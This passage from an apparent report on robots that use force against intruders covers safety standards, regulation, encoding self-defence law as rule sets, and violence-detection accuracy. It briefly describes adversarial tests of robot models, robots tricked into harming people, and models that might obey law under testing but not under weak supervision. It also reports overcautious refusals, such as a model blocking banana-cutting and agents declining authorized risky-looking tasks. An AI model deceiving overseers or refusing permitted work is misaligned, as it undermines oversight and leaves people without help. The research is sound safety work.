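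The guidance also requires the force limit to be reliable. A single fault must not disable it, and its control system must meet "performance level d", which means less than one dangerous failure per million hours of operation. For a household robot, this suggests keeping the force limit separate from the AI model that chooses its movements. If the model misinterpreted "grab his arm", the hardware could still prevent a crushing grip, but it could not detect whether the robot had grabbed the wrong person. *Physical AI* notes that force sensors can detect an overload but cannot verify that the robot has interpreted its task correctly.

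Two other standards cover more than physical injury. The British guide BS 8611, published in 2016 and since revised, asks designers to consider ethical hazards such as deception and loss of privacy. The 2016 edition says that nobody should design robots solely or primarily to kill or harm humans, and that people should be able to find out who is responsible for a robot. A housekeeping robot that occasionally restrains burglars would satisfy the first principle, because harm is not its main purpose.

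IEEE 7001, a 2021 standard from the engineers' association IEEE, sets levels of transparency for different groups, including users, bystanders, accident investigators and lawyers. It could help establish what a robot had detected and why it closed its hand. A clear record gives a court better evidence than the owner's memory, though it does not make an unlawful grip lawful.

### Binding rules in Europe

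The EU's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive on January 20, 2027. Manufacturers must assess and reduce the risks of their machines before selling them, considering intended use and foreseeable misuse. If a machine follows a harmonized standard (one the EU has officially recognized), authorities presume it meets the requirements the standard covers. ISO wrote the revision of ISO 13482 with this presumption in mind and included an annex matching the standard's clauses to the regulation.

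The regulation protects anyone in a machine's danger zone, with no exception for intruders, so it covers a burglar within reach of a robot's arm. If a company advertised that its robot could restrain intruders, restraint would become an intended use and the company would have to assess the risks to the person restrained. The company might have to assess those risks even if it didn't advertise the feature, since it is foreseeable that a customer would tell a capable robot to grab someone.

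If a machine's behavior evolves through learning, the regulation also requires that its control system not make it act beyond its defined task and movement space. This limit could be difficult to meet for a robot like NEO, if it can turn any prompt into a new action. A manufacturer might define the task as "household assistance", but that would be too vague to settle whether the task included seizing a visitor. The regulation also requires an outside body to check certain learning systems that perform safety functions.

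The regulation excludes weapons and machines specially designed for military or police purposes, but not private security robots. It also excludes electrical household appliances that other EU safety laws cover. Robot vacuum cleaners usually fall under those laws. A humanoid that cleans, carries and guards is harder to classify, but some safety law would apply either way. One such law is the General Product Safety Regulation, which has required consumer products to be safe since December 2024, with particular regard for children and older people.

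The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, treats AI as high-risk if it is either a machine or a machine's safety component, and machinery law requires an outside assessment. High-risk AI carries further duties, including risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. These duties were originally set to apply to such products from August 2, 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to August 2, 2028.

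Since February 2025, the EU AI Act has prohibited using AI to predict that a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. This would rule out a guard robot that classed visitors as likely burglars from their personal profiles alone, but not one that reacted to someone breaking a door. The Act does not set out when a robot may use force in either case.

### The United States and China

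The United States does not require household robots to be approved before they are sold. The Consumer Product Safety Commission can set mandatory standards, but it must rely on a voluntary standard if that standard would adequately reduce the risk and most companies are likely to follow it. The commission has no mandatory standard specifically for household humanoids.

The commission mostly acts after a product goes on sale. Companies must report to it, normally within 24 hours, if they learn that a product has a defect that could create a substantial hazard or poses an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. The commission can then seek a recall. If robots repeatedly mistook guests for burglars and broke their fingers, the manufacturer would probably have to report it. A robot that held guests without hurting them might not raise a product safety issue, even if each hold was unlawful.

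In the United States, a patrol robot leased to a warehouse is usually not a consumer product, so consumer product rules do not cover it. Workplace safety law requires the employer to protect its workers from recognized hazards but does not give trespassers the same protection. Trespassers, the people a security robot is most likely to confront, therefore depend largely on criminal and civil law for protection.

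China is writing standards specifically for humanoid robots. A 2025 standard grades their intelligence on five levels, and in early 2026 an industry ministry committee published a framework for future standards that includes a branch on safety and ethics. The framework does not itself set limits on gripping people. Many Chinese national standards are only recommended, so a limit in one of these would bind manufacturers only if the government made it mandatory or another rule required it.

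### Safe force and lawful force

A certificate of compliance can show that a robot's force stayed below a set limit under test conditions and that the mechanism enforcing the limit was reliable, but not that the robot had grounds to touch anyone.

Suppose the household robot grips the stranger's wrist at 2 a.m. with 100 newtons, well below the limit of 160. If he is swinging at the resident, the owner can probably justify the grip. If he has dropped the laptop and is trying to leave, and nobody has grounds to arrest him, the same grip is an unlawful restraint. The force sensor would record 100 newtons in both cases, and also if the robot had gripped the resident's nephew by mistake.

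Lawful force can also exceed the limits. If the stranger were stabbing the resident, a housemate could lawfully shove him away as hard as necessary, even if it hurt him. A robot that could push with only 140 newtons might fail to move him. A limit near the onset of pain may be too low for saving a life, though it makes sense for protecting a laptop and would help a robot meet the Model Penal Code's ban on devices that create a substantial risk of serious injury.

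A standard for brief, low-force holds would be a safer first step than higher force limits for emergencies. Manufacturers could ask for those higher limits, but the robot would then need to recognize an emergency reliably, and a mistake would do more harm. The standard for holds would need to limit how long they last, ban contact with the neck, require tests on people who struggle, set stricter limits for children and frail adults, and make the robot let go automatically in a fire or when it starts to fall.

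## Can self-defense law be written into a robot's software?

Unlike a limit on grip strength, which can be a single number, a rule about when a robot may grip someone needs conditions and exceptions, and these differ between jurisdictions. Engineers would have to write them into a **rule set**, a machine-readable statement of what a robot may do in a given jurisdiction. The rule set could be written in formal logic or in plain sentences for an AI model to interpret. Either way, engineers could add a limit on force that no rule set can override.

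### Rules that other rules can override

Self-defense law consists largely of exceptions. The law forbids hitting people, but makes an exception for defending oneself against an attacker. New York limits that exception with a duty to retreat, which has its own exception for people in their homes.

**Defeasible deontic logic** suits rules of this kind. It is "deontic" because its conclusions are duties, prohibitions and permissions, and "defeasible" because a stronger rule can override a conclusion that would otherwise follow. A paper on traffic rules in *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (2023) lists its parts:

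- Facts describe the situation, such as "the door is broken".
- Strict rules always hold.
- Defeasible rules hold unless contrary evidence defeats them.
- Defeaters block a conclusion without proving the opposite.
- A superiority relation ranks rules that conflict.

A household robot might have a defeasible rule (one that allows exceptions) that anyone who breaks a door at night is an intruder. If the person calls the resident by name, another rule, called a defeater, could block that conclusion without establishing that the person is a relative.

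*Annotated Defeasible Logic* (2017) contains a miniature law of self-defense. Person A has injured person B and claims that B was threatening A. The rules are:

- injury, no justification ⇒ liability
- threat ⇒ justification
- stronger ⇒ no justification

The third rule lets B reply that A was the stronger of the two. Real law doesn't deny self-defense to strong people, but the rule serves as a sample rebuttal. If B did threaten A and A was stronger, and neither rule outranks the other, the logic leaves open whether A had a justification. The outcome then depends on the burden of proof. In the paper's civil case, a credible argument that A had no justification is enough to make A liable. A isn't liable in the criminal case, which requires stricter proof. A robot's designer should apply the strict standard to the justification instead, and let the robot use force only if its justification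 survives every rebuttal.

*Programming Languages and Law* (2022) surveys programming languages that researchers have built for law. Catala handles statutory definitions with exceptions, and PROLEG handles burdens of proof by giving conclusions a default value when there is no evidence. Where the law is ambiguous, s(LAW) gives a separate answer for each way of resolving the ambiguity. A robot could treat disagreement among those answers as a reason not to touch anyone.

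### Lessons from traffic law

Automated vehicles are the most developed example of software that must follow different rules in different places. Most US states let drivers turn right at a red light after stopping, unless a sign forbids it, but New York City forbids the turn unless a sign allows it. In defeasible logic, a car needs a general ban on passing a red light, a stronger rule permitting the right turn, and a still stronger rule forbidding it in New York City. When the car arrives from New Jersey, the software only has to update the car's location.

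Researchers have encoded part of Germany's road code in a logic of events over time, and Queensland's overtaking rules in defeasible deontic logic, according to *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road* (2022). The paper proposes keeping the rules separate from the software that makes driving decisions, so that any autonomous vehicle could use them. With the same separation, a company that sells robots in several states could replace a Florida rule set with a New York one without retraining the software that moves the robot's arm.

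Robot designers could also repeat a mistake found in safety rules for automated cars, which is to impose a duty that can't always be met. *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* (2020) examines a set of these rules, one of which forbids hitting anyone from behind. A car can end up, through no fault of its own, where such a crash is unavoidable. The paper rewrites the rule to forbid deliberately causing the crash, so the duty no longer applies once the crash can't be prevented. A household robot with the rule "never touch a person" would have the same problem if a fleeing burglar ran into it.

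Another rule in the set requires drivers to give right-of-way and never take it. Traffic stops unless the rules also require that some car receives it. A robot could get stuck in a similar way if one rule forbade it to block a stranger's only exit and another forbade it to leave the resident unprotected.

Traffic law is still much easier to encode than self-defense law, because many traffic rules refer to things a car can measure, such as speed, distance and painted lines.

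### A governor for lethal force

The best-known early design for controlling a robot's use of force came from military research. *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System* (Arkin, Ulam and Duncan, 2009) describes a program, the governor, that checks each lethal action the robot's software proposes before the robot carries it out. If the action would break an ethical constraint, the governor replaces it with a "null response", so the robot doesn't carry it out. The governor also notifies the planning software, which can look for another plan, and reports the constraint at risk to the human operator.

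This works well for a gun, because not firing is a clear default. But if a robot already has hold of someone's wrist, a governor that only canceled new commands would leave the hand closed. The null response for a household robot would have to be opening its hand and, if there was room, backing away.

### Rules in plain sentences

Formal logic requires someone to define every condition in advance. A vision-language model, which handles images and text, can instead apply rules written in ordinary sentences to whatever the robot's camera shows. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) call a list of such rules a constitution. A designer puts the constitution at the start of the model's prompt.

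The Google DeepMind team generated most of its constitutions automatically. It started with ordinary pictures of homes and offices. An AI model proposed a dangerous change to each picture, such as adding a small child beside the robot, and an image generator made the change. The model then wrote safe and unsafe instructions for the scene, along with rules to prevent the unsafe ones. Software merged the rules into constitutions. Some of these went through "auto-amending", in which a model invented a case where a rule failed, rewrote the rule to cover it, and repeated the process.

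The same work produced the ASIMOV benchmark, which also draws on US hospital reports of injuries. Its validation set has 2,273 instructions, and people labeled 1,140 of them as desirable or undesirable. The score is the share of cases where the model matched the human label. In a second test, called "adversary" mode, the model was prompted to treat good as bad but still obey its constitution. The table shows some results for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

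| Constitution | Normal | Adversary | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| 32 rules from science fiction, amended twice | 85.8% | 78.9% | 82.3% |
| 128 rules from images, amended ten times | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

The headline result of 84.3 percent averages the two modes. In normal use, the best constitution in the table added only about four points, and the model without one was at a slight disadvantage because it had to answer a vaguer question. The constitutions helped far more when the model's own values were corrupted. Amending them did not always help, and ten rounds lowered the average score of Asimov's laws from 75.1 to 67.7 percent.

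Even at 87.7 percent agreement, the model disagreed with people on one instruction in eight, and those instructions mostly concerned everyday dangers such as stoves and knives. In a live demonstration, the model refused to let someone cut a banana because its constitution protected fragile items. A model that interprets "fragile" this broadly might also misapply a rule against "excessive force".

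Some of the generated rules would not suit a robot that defends people. One constitution requires the robot to obtain consent before any action, but a burglar is unlikely to consent to being stopped. Asimov's First Law forbids a robot to injure a human or to let one come to harm through inaction. In the hallway, that could rule out both hitting the stranger and standing by. Sermanet and colleagues do not recommend any single constitution, because rules need adapting to different legal and cultural contexts.

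They also propose a separate "safety brain", a second model that checks each command before it reaches the robot's body. They tested this check on seven driving situations in which an attacker had already tricked the main model into giving a dangerous command, such as hitting a pedestrian. The second model classified every case correctly with several of the constitutions, and also without a constitution when prompts made it reason step by step and warned it about tricks. Seven cases are too few to show that such a check is reliable, but they suggest that having a second model check commands may matter more than the exact wording of the rules.

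### Newer models and explicit limits

*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) used the next version of the benchmark to test whether models obey limits that apply to a particular robot body. For example, a prompt might explain that each arm can carry 10 kilograms, that heavier objects need both arms, and that the robot can lift nothing over 20 kilograms. The model had to point to the objects in a picture that the robot could safely lift. Depending on the model, it pointed to at least one forbidden object in 38.6 to 75 percent of cases.

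The leading models did much better at recognizing dangers in written descriptions, averaging 92.3 percent accuracy. On video, GPT-5 scored 40 percentage points lower than on text, and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 27 points lower. This matters for a guard robot, which would see the stranger through a camera rather than read a description of his actions. The team reduced violations of the physical limits by training models to reason about them before answering.

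Those models are now more than a year old. In July 2026 Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics ER 2, which plans a robot's tasks and passes the movements to other software. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports significant gains in following safety instructions and detecting people. The model stopped a humanoid when someone came near and let it resume only once the area was clear. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduced another benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, which measures whether a model refuses unsafe actions and asks a human for help when uncertain.

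These abilities would be useful in a guard robot, but to grip an attacker, the robot would have to override its behavior of stopping whenever a person comes close. Timing could also be a problem. When the model had to find the exact video frame in which an important event happened, such as when to stop pouring coffee, its answers were off by 0.96 seconds on average, which is longer than a punch takes. Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), also rules out this kind of guard work, because it forbids safety-critical uses in which a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone.

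### Language models and self-defense cases

*OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Jeong and Lee, 2026) is the closest test of whether language models can apply self-defense law. Jeong and Lee collected 3,412 South Korean criminal judgments, including 431 acquittals based on self-defense or another justification. They gave models the facts and asked for a verdict in three stages, covering the elements of the crime, any justification, and the defendant's capacity for blame.

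One small model, Qwen-2.5-7B, wrongly convicted 86 percent of the defendants whom courts had found justified. Jeong and Lee attribute these errors to the judgments' descriptions of the facts, which follow the prosecution's account. They added a "lawyer agent", the same model with instructions to argue for the defendant at each stage. The wrongful conviction rate in the justification cases fell to 17 percent, but across the whole dataset, the share of guilty defendants whom the system acquitted rose from 10 to 31 percent. In assault cases, it often gave too much weight to self-defense claims when both sides had been fighting.

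One of the cases resembles the intruder example. After losing at cards, a 76-year-old man returned to the defendant's home with a knife, threatened to kill him and cut him. After someone took the knife away, the defendant pinned the man to the floor with a knee on his neck for about ten minutes, calling the police twice, and the man died. The model's first answer was that this force was unjustified because the danger had passed once the man was disarmed and on the floor. The facts stayed the same, but after the lawyer agent pointed out that the man was still struggling and making threats, the model changed its answer, which then matched the court's acquittal.

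The models in the study are small or fairly old, and the best current ones may do much better. The method would still need changing before a robot could use it. Courts give defendants the benefit of the doubt, so a lawyer agent that argues for the person who used force makes sense in a trial. But a robot decides before anyone is hurt, so its lawyer agent should argue for the stranger it is about to grab. The full procedure would also need to be faster, since it took nearly seven seconds per case on a powerful workstation.

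### AI that obeys the law

Some legal scholars argue that a basic design goal for AI agents should be to obey human laws, even when the people they work for want otherwise (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, *Law-Following AI*, 2025). The paper mainly concerns agents that do expert work on computers, but its argument extends naturally to robots. A law-following robot would refuse a resident's order to keep hitting a burglar who had surrendered.

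Hernandez Delgado (2025) writes in *The Law-Following AI Framework* that the main innovation of law-following AI is to give AI agents legal duties without making them legal persons. A robot could then have a duty not to assault people while lacking any right to defend itself. She thinks the law could accommodate this but doubts that developers can reliably make a model obey, because it might follow the law during tests and break it when supervision weakens. More than forty scholars met in August 2025 to discuss these problems (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026, *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*).

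### A limit outside the model

A model that ignores a written weight limit may also ignore a written force limit, which is one more reason to keep the force limit outside the model. The force a robot applies should then be the smallest of three numbers:

applied force = min(requested force, rule-set limit, hardware limit)

Suppose the AI model outputs a grip force of 200 newtons, the local rule set allows 120, and the hardware limit is 100. The robot grips with 100 newtons, and would still do so if a faulty update raised the rule-set limit to 500.

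A circuit can limit an electric motor's turning force, or torque, by capping its current. But the force at the hand equals the torque divided by the distance between the joint and the line along which the hand pushes. With a cap of 30 newton-meters, an elbow joint could produce 100 newtons at a distance of 30 centimeters but 300 newtons at 10 centimeters. An engineer would therefore have to set the cap for the worst posture, or limit the force in the hand itself, for example with a clutch that slips. Neither measure would limit the force of the robot falling on someone.

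Google DeepMind also uses several layers of protection. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes a model that reasons about safety before acting and triggers low-level safety systems, such as collision avoidance, "when needed". For a robot that uses force deliberately, the low-level limit should always be on, because a model that has misread the scene may not trigger it. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* cautions that the feature that stops work when people approach is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". A current limiter or a clutch is simple enough for engineers to test and certify.

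### Running the intruder through two rule sets

The intruder example shows how a formal rule set would work, and where two jurisdictions would part ways. The rules below cover only the defense of people, so they would never let the robot grip a thief to save a laptop. They use seven yes-or-no conditions:

- **Unlawful attack:** someone is using or threatening force against the resident and has no right to.
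- **Imminence:** the attack is under way or will begin within seconds.
- **Necessity:** nothing milder that the robot could do would reliably stop the attack.
- **Proportionality:** the planned force is not out of balance with the threat, and is deadly only if the attack threatens death or serious injury.
- **Safe retreat:** the resident can get away in complete safety.
- **Deadly:** the robot's planned response is likely to cause death or serious injury.
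- **Home:** the resident is at home.

The rule set without a duty to retreat has two rules:

- Rule 1: ⇒ force forbidden
- Rule 2: unlawful attack, imminence, necessity, proportionality ⇒ force permitted

Rule 2 outranks rule 1. The robot may not use force by default, but it may if all four conditions hold. The rule set with a duty to retreat adds a third rule, which outranks rule 2:

- Rule 3: deadly, safe retreat ⇒ force forbidden

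A programmer can add the castle doctrine without touching the earlier rules, by writing a fourth that outranks them all:

- Rule 4: unlawful attack, imminence, necessity, proportionality, home ⇒ force permitted

In the table, the last column shows the rule set with the duty to retreat once rule 4 is added.

| What happens | Planned response | No duty to retreat | Duty to retreat | Duty, except at home |
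|---|---|---|---|---|
| The stranger carries the laptop toward the hallway | Grip his arm | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| He raises a fist at the resident | Grip his arm | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| He attacks with a knife, but the resident can safely lock herself in the bedroom | Push him down the stairs | Permitted | Forbidden | Permitted |
| He attacks with a knife in a public garage, but she can safely drive away | Push him down the stairs | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden |
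| He drops everything and runs | Keep hold of his arm | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |

The first two rule sets differ only when the planned force is deadly and the resident can safely leave. Under the duty to retreat, the robot could not push the stranger and would have to tell the resident to lock herself in the bedroom instead. Adding rule 4 removes the difference inside the home but not in the garage. For a robot that may only grip people gently, all three rule sets lead to the same result, so its maker would not need to encode the duty to retreat.

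### What the conditions leave out

The example is simple because someone has already decided whether each condition is met. In a real case, that is mostly what the parties argue about. In the example, necessity means that no milder response by the robot would work, and the chance to escape is a separate condition. English law treats that chance as only one factor in whether the force was reasonable, so an accurate English rule set would need a different structure, not just a different setting for the retreat rule.

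Researchers have already encoded Queensland's overtaking rules, and parts of its self-defense law would go into logic just as easily. The law has separate sections for provoked and unprovoked assaults, and the defenses also depend on whether the assault causes a reasonable fear of death or grievous bodily harm. But the basic test is whether the force was "reasonably necessary", which the Queensland Law Reform Commission's *Self-defence information sheet* (2023) explains as an attempt to balance the interests of the attacker, the defender and the community. No sensor can measure that balance, so a court has to assess it afterward, with witnesses, medical evidence and time to think, and another court might reasonably reach a different conclusion.

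The Korean case shows how much can depend on a single condition. A programmer might write a rule that the robot must let go once the attack is over. But that rule only restates the legal question in the case, which is whether the disarmed man's attack was over.

Engineers could replace "reasonable" with numbers, for instance by requiring a 95 percent probability of serious injury before the robot uses force. That would make the robot predictable, but the law sets no such number, and a court would not have to accept it.

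### Rules narrower than the law

A robot can stay within the law without reproducing it exactly, however. Its rules must permit only acts that the law allows, but they need not permit all of them. The programmer can therefore prohibit any act whose legality a lawyer would doubt. The essay *Law-Following AI 1* similarly defines law-following as compliance with some defined set of rules, rather than with every law.

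A narrow rule might read: "The robot may hold a person's forearm for up to ten seconds, with no more than 100 newtons, if it has seen that person strike someone, has told them to stop, and sees the attack continue. It must let go as soon as the attack stops." This rule avoids questions about deadly force, the duty to retreat, defense of property, and attacks that have not yet begun. A human housemate who did the same would probably be acting lawfully in all eight countries compared earlier.

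The same idea could work across borders through a **strictest-rule policy**, under which the robot does only what every jurisdiction it may work in allows. The maker then needs only one rule set, but a single strict law can restrict its robots everywhere. If the Massachusetts bill passed and the maker sold robots there, its robots could not hold an attacker's arm in Texas either.

Under narrow rules, the robot would stand by in some cases where a person could lawfully have helped. Under the sample rule, it could not grip the stranger when he raised his fist, only after he had struck the resident and was continuing to attack. A designer might accept this limitation in a household robot, since most homes now have no robot to defend them.

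A harder problem is that even narrow rules require some legal judgment. Force is lawful only against an unlawful attack, and the robot may not be able to tell whether an attack is unlawful. The resident might have started the fight, or the stranger might be a plainclothes detective making an arrest, as in *Young*. In either case, the robot could follow the sample rule exactly and still seize someone who had done nothing unlawful. Careful drafting can make such mistakes rare, but a rule based only on visible movements cannot prevent them all.

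### Updating the rules

A rule set also has to change when the law does. *An Algebraic Approach for Action Based Default Reasoning* (2019) gives the example of a car that must update its rules when temporary signs at roadworks set new speed limits. No sign would alert a robot to a change in self-defense law, so its maker would have to employ people to watch for changes in every jurisdiction where it sells robots.

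A common format would make it easier to write self-defense law into software. *Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving* (2022) describes LegalRuleML, a format for legal rules that can express duties and exceptions and that software can translate into different logics. Each rule should carry its jurisdiction and the date it takes effect. The maker should keep old versions, because a court will usually judge a robot's use of force by the law in effect at the time. If a robot is offline for so long that its rules expire, the safest fallback is for it to stop using force until it reconnects.

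Updating an AI model is riskier than updating a list of rules. In *PROSE*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) built 11,478 pairs of Chinese criminal cases that were as similar as possible except for one decisive condition, such as whether the conduct was unlawful. The models they tested sometimes kept the guilty verdict after the condition changed. Changing a model's internal activity could often correct this, but it could also weaken the model's correct verdict in the matching case. Their editing method reduces this side effect. A robot maker that retrained a model for a new law in Ohio would similarly have to check that it still behaved correctly in New York.

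### Testing and legal sign-off

Formal rules are much easier to test than a constitution. Seven yes-or-no conditions have 128 possible combinations, and a computer can check them all instantly. The rule set without a duty to retreat permits force in eight of them. Adding the duty to retreat cuts this to six, and adding the exception for the home brings it back to seven. A lawyer could review all eight cases in an afternoon. The constitution with the best average score on ASIMOV is about 298,000 characters long, roughly the length of a short novel. Sermanet and colleagues want people to review constitutions carefully before using them, but few companies would pay lawyers to review a document that long for each jurisdiction.

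A robot whose logic has been checked may still fill in the conditions incorrectly. To test for this, testers could adapt the Chinese method and stage pairs of scenes that differ in one fact, such as whether the stranger is swinging at the resident or shielding his eyes. They should also include scenes in which appearances mislead. *AgentBoundary* (2026) varied both how risky a software task looked and whether the AI agent had permission to do it. GPT-5.5 acted safely in 99.5 percent of the unauthorized tasks that looked routine, but completed only 28.7 percent of the authorized tasks that looked risky. A guard robot that behaved the same way would seldom grab the wrong person but would often fail to help. Testers would need to measure both failures, because a robot that never moved would never grab the wrong person.

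Some of these tests need real machines. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in AI systems with bodies, warns that tests of written answers reveal little about physical consequences, and that resetting a simulation does not show that a robot can recover in reality. Actors in padding could play the intruder and struggle against the robot's grip.

*ARC* (2026), a proposal for robot compliance, notes that the ASIMOV-Agentic test does not certify a whole system or settle what a specific robot is authorized to do at a specific site. A sign-off for a security robot should therefore name the hardware, the software version, the rule set and the site. A lawyer qualified in the jurisdiction should approve the list of situations in which the robot may use force, and an engineer should approve the evidence that the robot recognizes them. Any change to the software, the rule set or the strength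 of the robot's hands would require a new sign-off.

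## What should a robot do when it is unsure of the facts or of the law?

Even if a lawyer has approved its rules, a robot has to recognize an attack through its own cameras and microphones, often in the dark, and know which jurisdiction's rules to apply. If it is wrong about either, the force it uses to rescue someone can be an assault.

### Recognizing an attack

AI models are now good at noticing violence in a video but much worse at telling who is attacking whom. *What Helps Language-Model Agents Review Violent Video?* (Mokhtari, Mancas and Vandenbulcke, 2026) tested several systems on whether they could tell which of 799 clips a security operator would need to look at. The best system scored 0.968 out of 1 on a measure that combines the share of real incidents found with the share of alarms that were correct. Most of the clips came from films and online videos, and 499 of the 799 showed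 violence, a far higher share than a robot would see in a home.

Two people also judged some of the clips, and they relied on sound or speech for more than 85 percent of those they thought an operator should see. At the stricter of two settings, the software that labeled sounds detected 76 percent of the shootings they had heard, but only 25 percent of the fights and 11 percent of the abuse. A household robot would mostly need to hear blows and cries, which this software detected poorly.

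*A3Bench* (Baker, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) used multiple-choice questions about 2,683 clips, most four to eight seconds long, to test whether models understand each person's role. The best of 17 model configurations answered 47 percent correctly, while 34 human volunteers averaged 83.5 percent. On average, the models labeled 37 percent of victims and 32 percent of bystanders as aggressors. In a separate test of four models, most recognized 78 to 90 percent of aggressive clips but correctly judged only about 60 percent or fewer of the harmless ones. The newest OpenAI model in the study was GPT-5.1, so today's best models may do better.

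*Federated Learning for Video Violence Detection* (2025) found that vision-language models tended to label crime footage as normal when they were uncertain. A robot maker therefore can't assume that its software errs on the safe side, and has to measure both missed crimes and false alarms.

Accuracy also falls when the camera or the setting changes. In *Privacy-Preserving Smart Surveillance with Cross-Dataset Violence Detection and Decentralized Evidence Governance*, Coşkun, Çolhak and colleagues (2026) trained a small violence detector on one collection of street-camera footage. It scored 99.4 percent on new clips from the same collection, but only 64 and 63 percent on two others, where guessing would score about 50 percent. In *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability* (Rashidi, 2026), simple detectors of unusual events did no better than chance on unfamiliar cameras. Rashidi adds that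 unusual events aren't necessarily dangerous, since these datasets count a bicycle on a footpath as an anomaly. Every home is an unfamiliar setting for a new robot, whose camera also moves as it walks.

### Errors outside the laboratory

An official French evaluation on the government website Vie publique covers AI-assisted cameras that police and transport operators tried in 2024. During the Cannes film festival, the software raised 37,194 alarms. Operators dealt with 25,639 of them, and none required an officer on the ground. The gun detector reacted to outstretched arms and to people scratching their noses, but missed some guns that police officers carried close to their bodies. Better camera positions and settings improved the results later that year, when the software detected soldiers' weapons and a toy gun at the Christmas market. It still confused bag straps and strollers with guns.

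Even correct alerts were rarely useful. At the Paris transport operator RATP, the software raised 1,222 correct alerts and 324 false ones about people in forbidden areas during the Olympics, but only 11 mattered to the staff. An alert about a maintenance worker, for example, can be correct but useless. The evaluation also found that the software worked much worse at night, even with infrared cameras.

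Weapon detectors in the United States have had similar problems. In a 2024 trial in New York's subway, scanners raised 118 false alarms in 2,749 scans, according to City & State (2024). They found 12 knives and no guns, and the police would not say whether the knives were illegal (ABC News' *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns*). At most, about 9 percent of the alarms concerned a weapon. In November 2026, TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026) reported that a school had switched off its system because it kept mistaking everyday items for guns. But one school district's system identified six real firearms, according to Carder (2026) in *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?*

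### Scenes that look like something else

Some scenes would be hard to judge even with perfect vision, because the same movements can be lawful or unlawful.

Two teenagers play-fighting on a sofa make many of the movements of a real fight. Mokhtari and colleagues' instructions list ambiguous play-fighting as an example of a clip that a person might honestly be unable to judge. A robot in the room, unlike someone watching a clip, can ask whether everyone is all right. Laughter would be good evidence of a game, but a frightened victim might also say that everything is fine.

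A son who climbs through a window at 2 a.m. after losing his key looks much like a burglar. An AI model's judgment may also depend on how the question is worded. *As an AI Language Model, "Yes I Would Recommend Calling the Police"* (2024) tested models on home-security footage. In one example, which *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) retells, a stranger stood at a door. GPT-4 answered that no crime was happening but that someone should call the police. Human reviewers saw only a visitor waiting for someone to answer the door. GPT-4 is now an old model, but designers should still check that a robot's answers to "Is this an attack?" and "Should I step in?" are consistent.

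When a resident fights back against an attacker, the robot may arrive to find the resident on top of the attacker, hitting him. If the robot mistakes the resident for the aggressor and grips the resident's arm, it helps the attacker. A rule that the robot always sides with residents would fail when a resident attacks a guest or another resident. An abusive owner, for example, could use the robot against a partner.

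Police officers with a warrant may break down a door at dawn, carry guns and pin a resident to the floor. This looks like an attack but may be lawful. At a 2024 Paralympic venue, the French cameras flagged two police patrols that had entered a restricted zone. A burglar can also shout "police", so the robot can't rely on the shout alone. It could ask the emergency services to confirm the raid, and meanwhile touch nobody.

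Someone who knows the robot's rules could stage an attack to make it grab an innocent person or leave the door it is guarding. Researchers have shown that people can manipulate AI-driven robots into harming humans, as DeGeurin (2026) reports in *AI-powered robots can be tricked into slicing off fingers*.

In each of these scenes, the robot would do little harm by asking what is going on, whichever explanation was true. But gripping someone could be lawful under one explanation and an assault under the other.

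### Why most alarms would be false

Even a very accurate detector can be wrong most of the times it raises an alarm, because real attacks are rare. All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 suspicious events is a real attack, and that the robot's software detects 99 percent of attacks and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of harmless events. Out of a million suspicious events, 100 are attacks and 999,900 are harmless. The software flags 99 of the attacks and about 1,000 of the harmless events. The share of alarms that are real is therefore:

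99 ÷ (99 + 1,000) ≈ 9%

That may be good enough for sounding an alarm. About 1,000 people would have to put up with a siren or a question from a robot, and 99 victims may get help. The main danger is that owners will tire of false alarms and switch the robot off.

The software is not accurate enough for a robot to rely on when gripping someone's arm. The robot would seize about 1,000 people who had done nothing wrong in order to stop at most 99 attackers. An owner who knew that only 9 percent of alarms were real could hardly claim to reasonably believe, from an alarm alone, that an attack was under way. For 95 percent of the grips to be correct, the software would have to wrongly flag no more than about one harmless event in 190,000.

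The result depends heavily on how common attacks are among the events in which the robot considers force. Suppose it considers force only after someone breaks down a door at night, and that 1 in 10 of these events is an attack. The same software would then be right about 99 percent of the time if its error rate stayed the same. The error rate would probably rise, however, because the remaining harmless events would include police raids and other cases that are hard to tell from attacks.

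A robot can also learn more by starting with something milder than force. Suppose a loud warning ends 80 percent of the attacks and clears up 95 percent of the false alarms, because harmless people stop or explain themselves. A remote operator then reviews the remaining cases and correctly judges 95 percent of the attacks and 95 percent of the false alarms.

| Stage | Real attacks | Harmless events | Share that are real |
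|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious events | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
| The software raises an alarm | 99 | 1,000 | 9% |
| The scene continues after a warning | 19.8 | 50 | 28% |
| The operator confirms an attack | 18.8 | 2.5 | 88% |

The robot now grips about 21 people per million events instead of 1,100, although roughly one in eight of those 21 is still innocent. The calculation assumes that the operator's mistakes are independent of the software's, but a dark or blocked camera view could mislead both.

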